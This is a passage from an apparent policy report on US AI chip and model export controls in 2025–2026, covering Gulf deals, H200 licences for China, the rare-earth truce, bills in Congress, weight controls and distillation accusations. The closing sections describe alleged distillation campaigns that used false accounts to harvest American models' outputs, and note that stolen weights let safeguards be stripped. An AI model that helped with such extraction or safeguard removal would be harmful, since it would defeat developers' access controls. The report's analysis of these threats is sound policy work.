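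Commerce chooses among the proposals after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the White House science office. The chosen packages get priority for federal help such as loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and insurance against political risk. This help could matter to a government that wants American AI but can't finance a data center, and might otherwise accept an offer from a Chinese company backed by state credit.

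In the October notice, Commerce asked the public 28 questions, some of them very basic, such as what makes a company eligible, which countries should come first and whether foreign companies could take part. It received 238 comments. In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, the White House answered the question about foreign companies with a "National Champions Initiative", which lets partner countries' own companies join American packages.

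The Emirati agreement came two months before the order, so the program did not produce it. Every package must still comply with export controls. A group selling to Saudi Arabia could win a federal loan and then have to wait for a license from BIS.

Its value depends partly on whether buyers or chips are in short supply. A loan that persuades Kenya to choose American chips over Chinese ones adds to American influence. If Nvidia could have sold the same chips in Virginia, the loan also moves compute out of the United States.

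### Pax Silica

The State Department has tried to organise the countries that make chips as well as those that buy them. On 12 December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a partnership covering the supply chain from minerals and energy through chip manufacturing to data centers and AI models. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration with the United States. Qatar and the UAE signed in January 2026 and India in February. The Netherlands, home of ASML, and Taiwan, home of TSMC, took part in the founding meeting without signing.

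Members say they will protect sensitive technology, look for joint projects and depend less on suppliers that could use that dependence to coerce them. The declaration is a political statement that does not bind members to adopt any particular export control, and it has no procedure for dealing with a member that ignores it.

Membership also does not entitle a country to chips. The UAE got its exemptions through a separate BIS rule, and Qatar needed its own agreement ten months after joining. Singapore, a founding signatory, is among the five countries that BIS added to the license requirement in November 2026. The partnership may still be useful for coordinating investment in minerals and factories, where the members' interests are closer than on controls.

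### The draft rule of March 2026

For a few weeks it looked as though the administration would turn its Gulf deals into a general rule. In early March 2026, Reuters and Bloomberg reported on a draft that would have required permission to export AI chips to almost every country, with requirements that depended on the size of the purchase. Installations of up to about 1,000 chips would have gone through a simple review. For 200,000 chips or more, the buyer's government would have had to give security assurances and invest in American AI infrastructure.

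This kept the Framework's worldwide reach but replaced its tiers with a scale of thresholds that would have been the same for French and Malaysian buyers. A large enough buyer could have paid to exceed the top threshold, which the Framework had not allowed.

Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March, before publishing it. Officials had rejected comparisons with the Framework and said they were discussing how to formalise the approach used in the Middle Eastern agreements. A government that wants a very large number of chips therefore has no published terms to consult and has to infer them from the Gulf states' deals.

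### Deals compared with quotas

**Predictability.** The Framework set how many chips companies could have in each quarter up to 2027, but the rule did not last long enough for anyone to rely on it. The Emirati deal did deliver chips, though its terms have changed repeatedly. In 14 months, G42 went from an announcement to a limited license to an unlimited approval that lasts nine months, but a data center takes years to pay for itself. The Qatari agreement lasts through 2028, almost to the end of President Trump's term.

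Deals also depend more on particular people. When Jensen Huang briefly lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Hancock that Huang's relationships with Gulf leaders would be hard to replace quickly. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute was less worried because the agreements are between governments.

The administration's best argument for country-by-country deals is that a negotiator can ask each country for what it has to offer. A quota would not have secured matching investments from the UAE or let Washington delay licenses until the investors had made plans. Soon after the Framework's withdrawal, Steptoe (2025) pointed out that officials could gain bargaining power by tightening license requirements before negotiating exceptions. It also expected other countries, including EU members, to protect themselves by developing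 their own AI or by making themselves indispensable to the United States.

This leverage is strongest before the chips arrive. By approving the eight American companies with no expiry date, BIS gave up the chance to bargain over each of their shipments. It can take a company off the list, probably without public comment, since it created the list that way. But cutting off a half-built gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi would hurt OpenAI and Nvidia as well as G42. The April 2027 deadline keeps more pressure on G42.

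**Equal treatment.** Poland and India resented being in Tier 2, and dropping the Framework removed that grievance for most of the countries that had it. The Framework would have allocated Israel, also in Tier 2, about 50,000 H100s. Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) reports that Nvidia's partners now plan to use more than 200,000 newer chips there by 2030. Exporters need no license to supply them.

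Treatment of the countries that do need licenses has become less equal. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar each obtained different terms through money, military help or both. Jordan also needs licenses, but it cannot finance a gigawatt of data centers in Texas to get better terms. The Framework would have given it the same allocation as Saudi Arabia, with a presumption of approval. The current approach makes sense if chips should go to whoever is most useful to the United States, but it may make most countries less willing to regard American technology as a dependable default.

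Under the tiers, BIS would have had to administer quotas for more than a hundred countries, often relying on buyers' signed statements. The deals involve a few very large sites, which are easier to watch. BIS also has an export control officer stationed in the UAE. It expects the July rule to save it only about 50 license applications a year, which suggests that few transactions are involved.

The Framework's security standards were public, however, whereas Commerce described Qatar's only in outline when it announced the deal. Commerce calls them "rigorous," but outsiders can't judge whether they match those of the Framework or of the Emirati agreement. Steptoe warned that case-by-case rules could leave gaps through which chips reach blacklisted Chinese companies. BIS normally attaches conditions to export licenses, but approved recipients in the UAE no longer need one. They remain subject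 to the general restrictions on end users and end uses, and exporters must still keep records of their shipments. Any stricter duty to screen customers now has to come from the agreement between the two governments or from the rules on remote access.

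## 2025 and 2026: selling AI chips to China under conditions

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. That summer it allowed the sales again in return for a share of the revenue. In January 2026 it opened the way for sales of the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's TPP. By then Chinese officials were limiting how many American chips their own companies could buy.

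### The H20 in 2025

On 9 April 2025 US officials told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell its H20 chip in China. A few days later they said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall below every limit in BIS's 2023 rules. Officials therefore based the new requirement on the chip's memory and link speeds, saying that buyers might use it in a Chinese supercomputer. AMD's comparable chip, the MI308, needed a license too. Nvidia was left with stock it could not sell and took a $4.5 billion charge.

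In July Nvidia announced that officials had promised it licenses after all. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the H20 as a "negotiating chip" in that year's trade talks with China. In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. He said he had first asked for 20%.

The payment had a weak legal basis. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for license applications. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not published any regulation requiring the payment. The arrangement was also hard to reconcile with the reason officials gave in April, because a 15% payment does not make a chip less useful in a military supercomputer. Trump responded that the H20 was obsolete.

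Sales under these conditions brought in little money. On 31 July Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, and then discouraged companies from buying it. The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had taken offense at Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's remark that the United States wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to its technology. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter when the license requirement began.

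### The H200 and the rule of January 2026

Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if 25% went to the United States. He kept Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips off limits. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for the change for months, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

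BIS turned the announcement into a rule on 15 January 2026. Officials now weigh an application case by case if the chip falls below two ceilings and the exporter makes a series of certifications. The chip's TPP must be under 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The manufacturers' specifications give these results:

| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations per second, in trillions | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Under both ceilings |
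|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 because it is the same processor with more and faster memory. BIS evidently set both ceilings just above the MI325X. It also fixed the weakness that the H20 had exposed in its 2023 formula by including memory bandwidth, although a bandwidth limit of 6,500 still allows chips that are very good at running models.

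Half a B200 would have a TPP of 18,000 and a bandwidth of 4,000, so Nvidia could in theory have designed a smaller Blackwell chip within the limits. It had designed the A800, the H800 and the H20 for China after seeing earlier limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security prevented this by covering only products already on sale in the United States when it published the new rule.

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell 50,000 H200s to Tencent. It must first report how many H200s it has shipped to customers in the United States. The total TPP of the H200s it exports to China and Macau may not exceed half the total TPP of those US customers have received since the chip's launch. If US customers have received 2 million H200s, the limit for China and Macau is 1 million. If Nvidia has already exported 960,000 there, it can sell Tencent only 40,000.

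The cap depends only on how many H200s American companies buy. These companies also own large numbers of Blackwell chips, so their lead in total compute over the chips sold to China would be greater than two to one. Once they stop buying H200s, the cap stops growing.

Nvidia must also show that the sale will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American customers. This is easy to certify for chips already in a warehouse but much harder for new ones, because TSMC makes the H200 and the B200 on closely related processes. As long as capacity on those processes is short, almost any new H200 for China uses some that an American customer might have wanted.

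Nvidia must also confirm that the chips are not for a military or intelligence user, describe the security of Tencent's data center, and list the Chinese and other restricted customers who will use the chips remotely. A buyer that rents out computing needs BIS's agreement to pass model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the license. Alibaba runs a large cloud business and publishes open-weight models. Read literally, this condition would stop it from publishing a model it had trained on licensed H200s. But BIS would have trouble proving which chips Alibaba had used.

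Finally, an independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no faster than Nvidia stated. The case-by-case policy covers only exports from the United States, and BIS still presumes denial for chips sent to China from anywhere else. Because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, they have to cross the Pacific twice. Bringing them through the United States lets the government collect its 25% as a tariff when they enter the country, which is easier to defend under the Constitution than a charge on exports.

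BIS also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites in other countries. Alibaba therefore has some chance of getting approval for H200s in Hangzhou, but little chance for a data center in Johor.

### Licenses granted and chips delivered

BIS treats license data as confidential, but the 2018 Act lets certain committees of Congress release it. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released data on AI chips for China. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that companies applied to send more than 3.4 million chips there between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the Commerce Department approved about 879,000. If all the approved chips were H200s, they would total about 13.9 billion TPP. The AI Diffusion Framework would have allocated an ordinary Tier 2 country, such as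 Poland or India, 0.79 billion TPP for three years.

Tencent could buy 150,000 chips, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. The Pentagon lists all four as Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former American official, said it was "astonishing" that more than 30% of the chips had gone to such companies. He doubted that the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the applications.

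His percentage is right for chips licensed (272,000 of 879,000), but the figures do not show how many arrived. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), citing Bloomberg Law, adds that the Pentagon put some buyers on its list only after Commerce had approved their licenses. The list also has no direct effect on export licensing. Commerce replied that its January rule imposes significant security requirements. But three people told The Information (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*) that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, which gives McGuire's doubt some support.

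For months the licenses produced almost no deliveries. In January Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents not to let the H200 in. In May about ten Chinese companies had American approval, but none had received a chip. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

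That month, according to The Information, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models. The total might be below 200,000, and officials wanted the companies to run models on Chinese processors where possible. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) explains that each company had to keep most of its American-licensed chips outside the mainland.

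Many of them apparently went to Hong Kong. Two people told Reuters in November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, pending Chinese permission to cross the border, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Running all 600,000 in Hong Kong would take 420 megawatts for the chips alone, more than the city could easily spare.

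Nvidia's accounts suggest a smaller number. On 17 November Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At about $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, which is roughly consistent with several companies having 10,000 each. At the same price, 600,000 chips would be worth about $18 billion. Kessler's testimony suggests that almost all of them must have arrived after mid-July, so either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales or Reuters' sources overstated the number.

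Kress also said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China, but did not say why or for how long. Chinese officials had not approved large imports, and the mood in Washington had hardened. At the beginning of December 2026, Chinese companies had American permission to buy hundreds of thousands of chips but had received perhaps a tenth of them, and no date had been announced for more.

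At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 10,000 H200s would take almost ten months to train a model at the Framework's threshold of 10^26 operations. The 75,000 that Alibaba had permission to buy would take about 39 days.

### Does selling chips keep China dependent?

The argument for selling is mainly about software. Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, Nvidia's own system, and a company that moves to Huawei's chips has to rewrite and retest much of its code. If Chinese developers can keep buying from Nvidia, they have less reason to switch. Huawei then loses revenue and the demanding customers who would find faults in its products, while the United States keeps a supplier's influence over Chinese AI.

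Opponents reply that Chinese developers lack compute more than anything else, as DeepSeek's founder has complained. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that lawmakers and expert witnesses at a House hearing in January 2026 doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but warned that more American chips could help it do so. Mast said that if Nvidia sold its chips freely, China would "likely overtake us". In April, after a classified briefing, he and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee (2026) said that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment had strengthened the American advantage. They published no evidence, so outsiders cannot check how far the agencies agreed.

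The two sides agree that Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips, but disagree about whether an H200 sold to Alibaba replaces a Huawei chip or adds to China's total compute. As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, the H200 adds compute without taking a sale from Huawei. If Huawei had unsold chips, the H200 could take a sale from it.

Buyers' behaviour in 2026 suggests a shortage of AI chips in China. Companies sought licenses for 3.4 million chips. By the end of October an unofficial seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips, which no Chinese company could legally import, cost more than 20 million yuan. Some of the increase may reflect higher prices worldwide, but buyers with a satisfactory Chinese alternative would not pay three times as much for a chip that Nvidia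 launched in 2024.

The Chinese government's instructions weaken the dependence argument even more, because supporters of sales tend to assume that Chinese companies decide for themselves what to buy. Officials allowed the H200 in for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and tried to reserve the work of running models for domestic suppliers. The government lets in enough American chips to fill the worst gaps and keeps the rest of the market for Huawei and its Chinese rivals, so China gains a good deal of capability without becoming very dependent on American suppliers.

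Other purchases support part of the case for selling. AsiaOne also describes orders by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker and comply with the export rules. The cards' combined list price is over $35 billion, or roughly $12,000 each. So four years after the first controls, the biggest Chinese companies still want to run Nvidia's software. But if they will order millions of weaker cards to do so, the United States may not need to sell them the H200 to keep them as Nvidia customers.

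Influence over a customer also depends on being a steady supplier. Washington cut off H20 sales to China in April 2025, offered the chip again in July and then asked for a percentage of the revenue. Even if the idea of gaining influence through sales was sound, these reversals gave China a reason to limit its dependence and gave Chinese officials a strong argument for buying from Huawei.

On the evidence so far, the opponents of sales have the better case. Their case would weaken if Chinese factories made enough good chips that Huawei had to compete for customers, though Chinese officials could still protect Huawei by refusing import permits. The sales have probably done little for either side's purposes yet, because so few chips have arrived.

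### Rare earths and the rule on affiliates

The chip decisions were also part of a wider trade dispute. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals needed for the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and aircraft. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods, China began to restrict exports of some of them. This gave China a faster way to apply pressure than the United States had with its chip controls, because a shortage of rare earths can stop a car factory within weeks, whereas a shortage of AI chips slows a developer over months or years.

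On 30 September 2025 BIS published a rule that automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies, adding their shares together. Until then a listed company could often avoid the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary that BIS had not listed. Under the new rule, if one listed company owned 30% of a subsidiary and another owned 25%, the subsidiary would need a license for the same goods as its owners.

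China greatly widened its rare-earth controls nine days later. At Busan the two governments agreed to a truce, under which China suspended the October controls for a year and BIS suspended its affiliates rule until 9 November 2026. Most of what each side gave up was only a few weeks old. China's original controls of April 2025 stayed in force.

The affiliates rule matters less for AI chips than for other goods, because every buyer in China already needs a license for those chips. BIS expected the suspension to save exporters only 245 license applications in a year, according to the Federal Register. But the rule does affect who can qualify for an H200, because the January 2026 conditions exclude companies on the Entity List. While the rule is suspended, a listed company's majority-owned subsidiary is not automatically excluded unless BIS has also listed it by name.

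Under the BIS suspension, the rule would return automatically on 10 November 2026. In late September, as Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit, Bessent announced that the truce would continue until 10 January 2027. He said China was buying the soybeans it had promised but not enough of other farm products, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). The governments also agreed to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and to set up communication on AI, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). Bessent wanted that communication to include a channel for serious AI incidents.

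On 9 November, a day before the affiliates rule would have returned, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed it until 10 January. China extended its own waivers for two months on the same day, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It later extended a separate suspension of restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). Chipmakers use gallium and germanium.

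Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", a phrase they had introduced in May. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination on AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control. The account omits chip controls, rare earths and the truce, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the disputes over AI chips and export controls as unresolved.

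Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, told Reuters that China had won an easing of the technology embargo and that the United States had "gained nothing" strategically. That is a little harsh, because suspending the October 2025 controls spared American manufacturers a much worse shortage. But rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, said his country had learned to carry out its promises "step by step", so it always has something left to withhold.

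The H200 was also losing its value as a concession. China has little reason to give up rare earths for permission to buy a chip that its own officials are keeping in Hong Kong warehouses. It still wants relief from restrictions on chipmaking equipment and the newest chips. American officials were less flexible about these restrictions in November, when they let the rule on renting chips abroad take effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, less than a month before the truce was due to expire.

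### Bills in Congress

Many members of Congress want to take these decisions away from the president. In October 2025, the Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the annual defence bill. The act would have made chip companies serve American customers before selling to China, but negotiators dropped it in December. BIS put a similar condition into its January rule, which leaves officials to judge whether an exporter has met it. Senators from both parties also introduced the SAFE Chips Act that December. It would require the Commerce Department to refuse licenses for 30 months for any chips better than those China could already buy.

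Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act has made more progress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 on 21 January 2026, according to Roll Call (2026). The bill would treat AI chips somewhat like weapons by requiring the administration to notify Congress of sales to adversaries and wait 30 days. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reports that the draft covered any chip at least as capable as the H20.

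That margin overstates the bill's chances. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reports that Republicans were uneasy about the H200 decision in private, but most avoided criticising Trump in public. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, opposed the bill and endorsed a post arguing that it would weaken the president's position against China, according to ArcaMax. That is a fair description, since Trump could not easily offer Xi a chip that Congress might block. The bill would also make American policy steadier, which is as important to the dependence argument as it is to the case against it.

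Even if the bill became law, Congress might rarely stop a sale. If the procedure worked as it does for weapons, both houses would have to pass a resolution against the sale and then override the president's veto. Congress has never blocked an arms sale in this way. The notifications might still have some effect, because companies and officials would know that lawmakers could see each sale beforehand. By contrast, the November release of license data came nearly six months after the last approval it covered, and even that was the most detailed disclosure ever made under the 2018 Act, according to Mast.

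The same committee has approved the Chip Security Act, which would strengthen safeguards against chips being diverted after a sale. In November a senator introduced a bill to end China's normal trade status. When Commerce defended its H200 licenses that month, it still cited the January rule as their basis, which indicates that Congress had not replaced the rule.

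## Controls on AI models, 2025 to 2026

The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 also required a license to send the weights of the most advanced closed-weight AI models abroad, the first US control of this kind. Nobody ever had to comply with it, and BIS removed it in November 2026. In practice, American developers have decided which countries and companies may use their best models. China has drafted controls on its own models.

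### What the Framework controlled

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave model weights their own entry on the Commerce Control List, under export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091. The entry covered unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Later training of the same model counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not.

A developer needed a license to send such weights to any country, and BIS would presume denial for countries outside Tier 1 (the United States and 18 partners). But companies headquartered in Tier 1 that met BIS's security rules could use a license exception to store weights anywhere except Macau and arms-embargoed countries. For example, OpenAI could have run its best model in its own data center in Johor, but it could not have sold a copy to a Malaysian bank without a license, which BIS expected to refuse.

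Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner normally counts as an export to that person's country, even if it happens in the United States. BIS waived this rule for employees of Tier 1 companies, so a Chinese engineer at Google could have worked on the weights without a license.

Published weights were exempt. BIS judged that they helped small companies and safety researchers, and that the best open-weight models were weaker than the best closed ones. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Users could also adapt a published model and keep the result private, as long as the extra training stayed within 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the amount needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher.

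BIS also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since nobody has a reason to steal a model worse than one they can download. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved. If a Chinese laboratory had published a model as capable as one that normally took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, American closed models trained with less than that would no longer have been controlled.

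The storage rules added requirements to the data center standards for validated end users. Weights had to be stored on machines that no other organisation used, and the operator had to limit how fast data could leave through each connection. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow, closely reviewed interface. For a model with a trillion 8-bit weights, or one terabyte, the six-month threshold is about 63 kilobytes per second. A popular chatbot sends out far more text than that, so in practice complying with the rule depended on the design of the interface.

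BIS also claimed authority over closed models trained abroad if the developer used chips that were subject to American rules. An Emirati company that trained a large enough model on Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi would have needed an American license to send the weights to Cairo. A Chinese company would have needed one to send its model to another firm in the same city. Gibson Dunn called the rule's scope "breathtaking" and doubted that foreign developers would know about the rule or submit to it. BIS would have had no practical way to detect most violations, because a file sent between two offices in Hangzhou does not go through an American company or customs officer.

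BIS decided in May 2025 not to enforce the Framework, but the text remained in the regulations for another 18 months. The law firm Pillsbury said companies were left to make "risk-based decisions" about it. The rule of 19 November 2026 deleted ECCN 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster.

### Why weights are harder to control than chips

One terabyte of model weights fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a 10-gigabit connection can transfer it in about 13 minutes. Copying weights, unlike stealing a chip, leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft for months, if at all.

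Losing one chip also does limited damage, whereas someone who steals a model's weights can copy them without limit and more easily remove the safeguards that stop the model from helping with, for example, a biological weapon. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore considered even one case of diversion of weights an extreme risk. A developer that publishes weights permanently gives up control of them, because it cannot recall the copies.

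A thief still needs chips to run a stolen model. Holding a terabyte of weights in memory takes at least 13 H100s, which a well-funded criminal group could obtain, but serving millions of people takes many thousands. Chip controls therefore limit what a government could do with a stolen model on a national scale, but they offer little protection against a small group that needs only a few answers. Stolen weights also go out of date as the developer trains better models.

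### Training compute as a measure of capability

BIS chose 10^26 operations because it needed a measure that developers could calculate before training. It argued that, for a given model design, more compute generally produces a better model. It promised to consider better measures if they appeared.

DeepSeek's R1, released a week after the Framework, showed how much the threshold could miss. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per active weight for each token, or word-fragment, of text. DeepSeek built R1 on its V3 model, which uses 37 billion weights for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

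6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

R1 was comparable to OpenAI's o1, but DeepSeek trained it with about a thirtieth of the compute set as the threshold. R1 was exempt anyway because DeepSeek published it, but an equally good closed model trained with the same compute would also have been free of controls.

Two other developments make training compute a weaker measure of capability. Models now give better answers when they use more compute on each question, but that compute does not count as training. A developer can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one. The new model may then be very capable despite a low count, because the count leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model.

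Better training methods also make any fixed threshold less useful over time. If they reduce the compute needed for a given result by two thirds each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), uses an economic model to show that controls on dangerous capabilities can weaken in this way even if the policy stays the same. It concludes that such controls give governments limited time, which they should use to build defences and to control the other things an attacker needs.

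BIS wanted to keep a particular dangerous capability from spreading, which would have required lowering the threshold every year. It also wanted to cover only the most advanced models, which would have required raising the threshold, as Gibson Dunn expected. BIS preferred the second aim because it thought controls on weaker models would fail once foreign developers had caught up.

Training compute still predicts fairly well which developers can build the strongest models in a given year, since they all have access to many of the same methods, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular model is dangerous. A regulator could use compute to decide which models to test, and base any restriction on the test results.

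### Limits set by developers

While BIS did not enforce its control, American developers restricted access through their own terms of service. OpenAI began blocking Chinese developers from its API in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and refused service to any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it does not serve, such as China. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, could no longer buy access to Claude. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that this would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

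BIS used a similar 50% test in its affiliates rule later that month, but soon suspended the rule under the trade truce with China. Anthropic's policy was not part of any negotiation between governments.

Developers have also withheld their strongest models from most customers. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organisations access so that they could fix their systems first. The partners it named at launch were American, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. The British government's AI Security Institute also tested the model. By November 2026 Anthropic was offering its newest model in two forms. Anyone in a supported country could use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working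 in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for access to Claude Mythos 5.2.

These limits apply to use, which the Framework mostly did not regulate. BIS had placed no new restrictions on using even the most advanced models over a network, and a Chinese company could legally have used them if the developer allowed it. A developer can refuse a customer, watch for misuse and close an account the same day, while keeping the weights on its own servers.

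But a foreign bank that wants Mythos now depends on the judgment of the company that developed it. Harithas's objection to the tiers, that countries resent being told they may not try, could apply here too. The developer can change its terms whenever its commercial interests change, and competitors don't have to adopt the same terms. The limits work only if the developer knows who its customers are.

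### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. The dispute is over allegations that Chinese laboratories used false identities to distill American models, in breach of the developers' terms.

Anthropic made its first detailed accusation of distillation in February 2026, against three laboratories. In June it accused Alibaba in a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to ThePrint, the company accused seven Chinese laboratories of distillation in that period, including Xiaomi's. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns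 targeting its Claude models* gives the figures for Alibaba, which Anthropic considered the largest case.

The US government took the same side on 8 September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory, accuses six companies of running such campaigns and adds that the Chinese government was probably aware of them.

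| Accuser | Accused | Scale alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts |
| Anthropic, September 2026, in The Jerusalem Post | Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges from May to July 2026; more than 3,500 accounts |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.AI | Billions of tokens since at least late 2024 |

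These quantities are large enough to matter for training a model. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that it had used about 800,000 training examples, most of them produced with R1, to teach several smaller models to reason. Anthropic's count of exchanges for Alibaba is almost 190 times that number. It averages about 43,000 exchanges per account in three months, which is hard to explain as ordinary use by individuals, although a business that builds a product on Claude could reach it.

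The numbers do not measure how much distillation improved the Chinese models. The NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work. Scale shows that the companies wanted the data, but measuring the benefit would require comparing a model trained with the data against one trained without it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also points out that the disclosures do not measure how important distillation is to China's AI sector as a whole.

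The advisory also has a problem with dates. According to the advisory, DeepSeek used a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and most of the listed models are newer than both. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but the period is still wrong for some models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025. Their list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These errors don't disprove the accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory's details.

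The replies from China mostly defend the technique. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called distillation common across the industry and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's questions. Distillation is common, but that does not address the alleged false accounts. The accusation against Anthropic has some force, since the company competes with these Chinese companies and has long argued for tighter controls on China. American developers also trained their models on other people's writing, often without permission, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books.

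Several Chinese laboratories probably collected answers from American models on a large scale. A developer can see unusual traffic on its own service, and the government reached a similar conclusion. It is unknown how much the laboratories gained. If they gained a lot, distillation would partly explain why Chinese models trail American ones by so little despite the chip controls. It would also suggest that Chinese laboratories could follow American ones closely but would struggle to overtake them by this method, because someone has to build the stronger model first.

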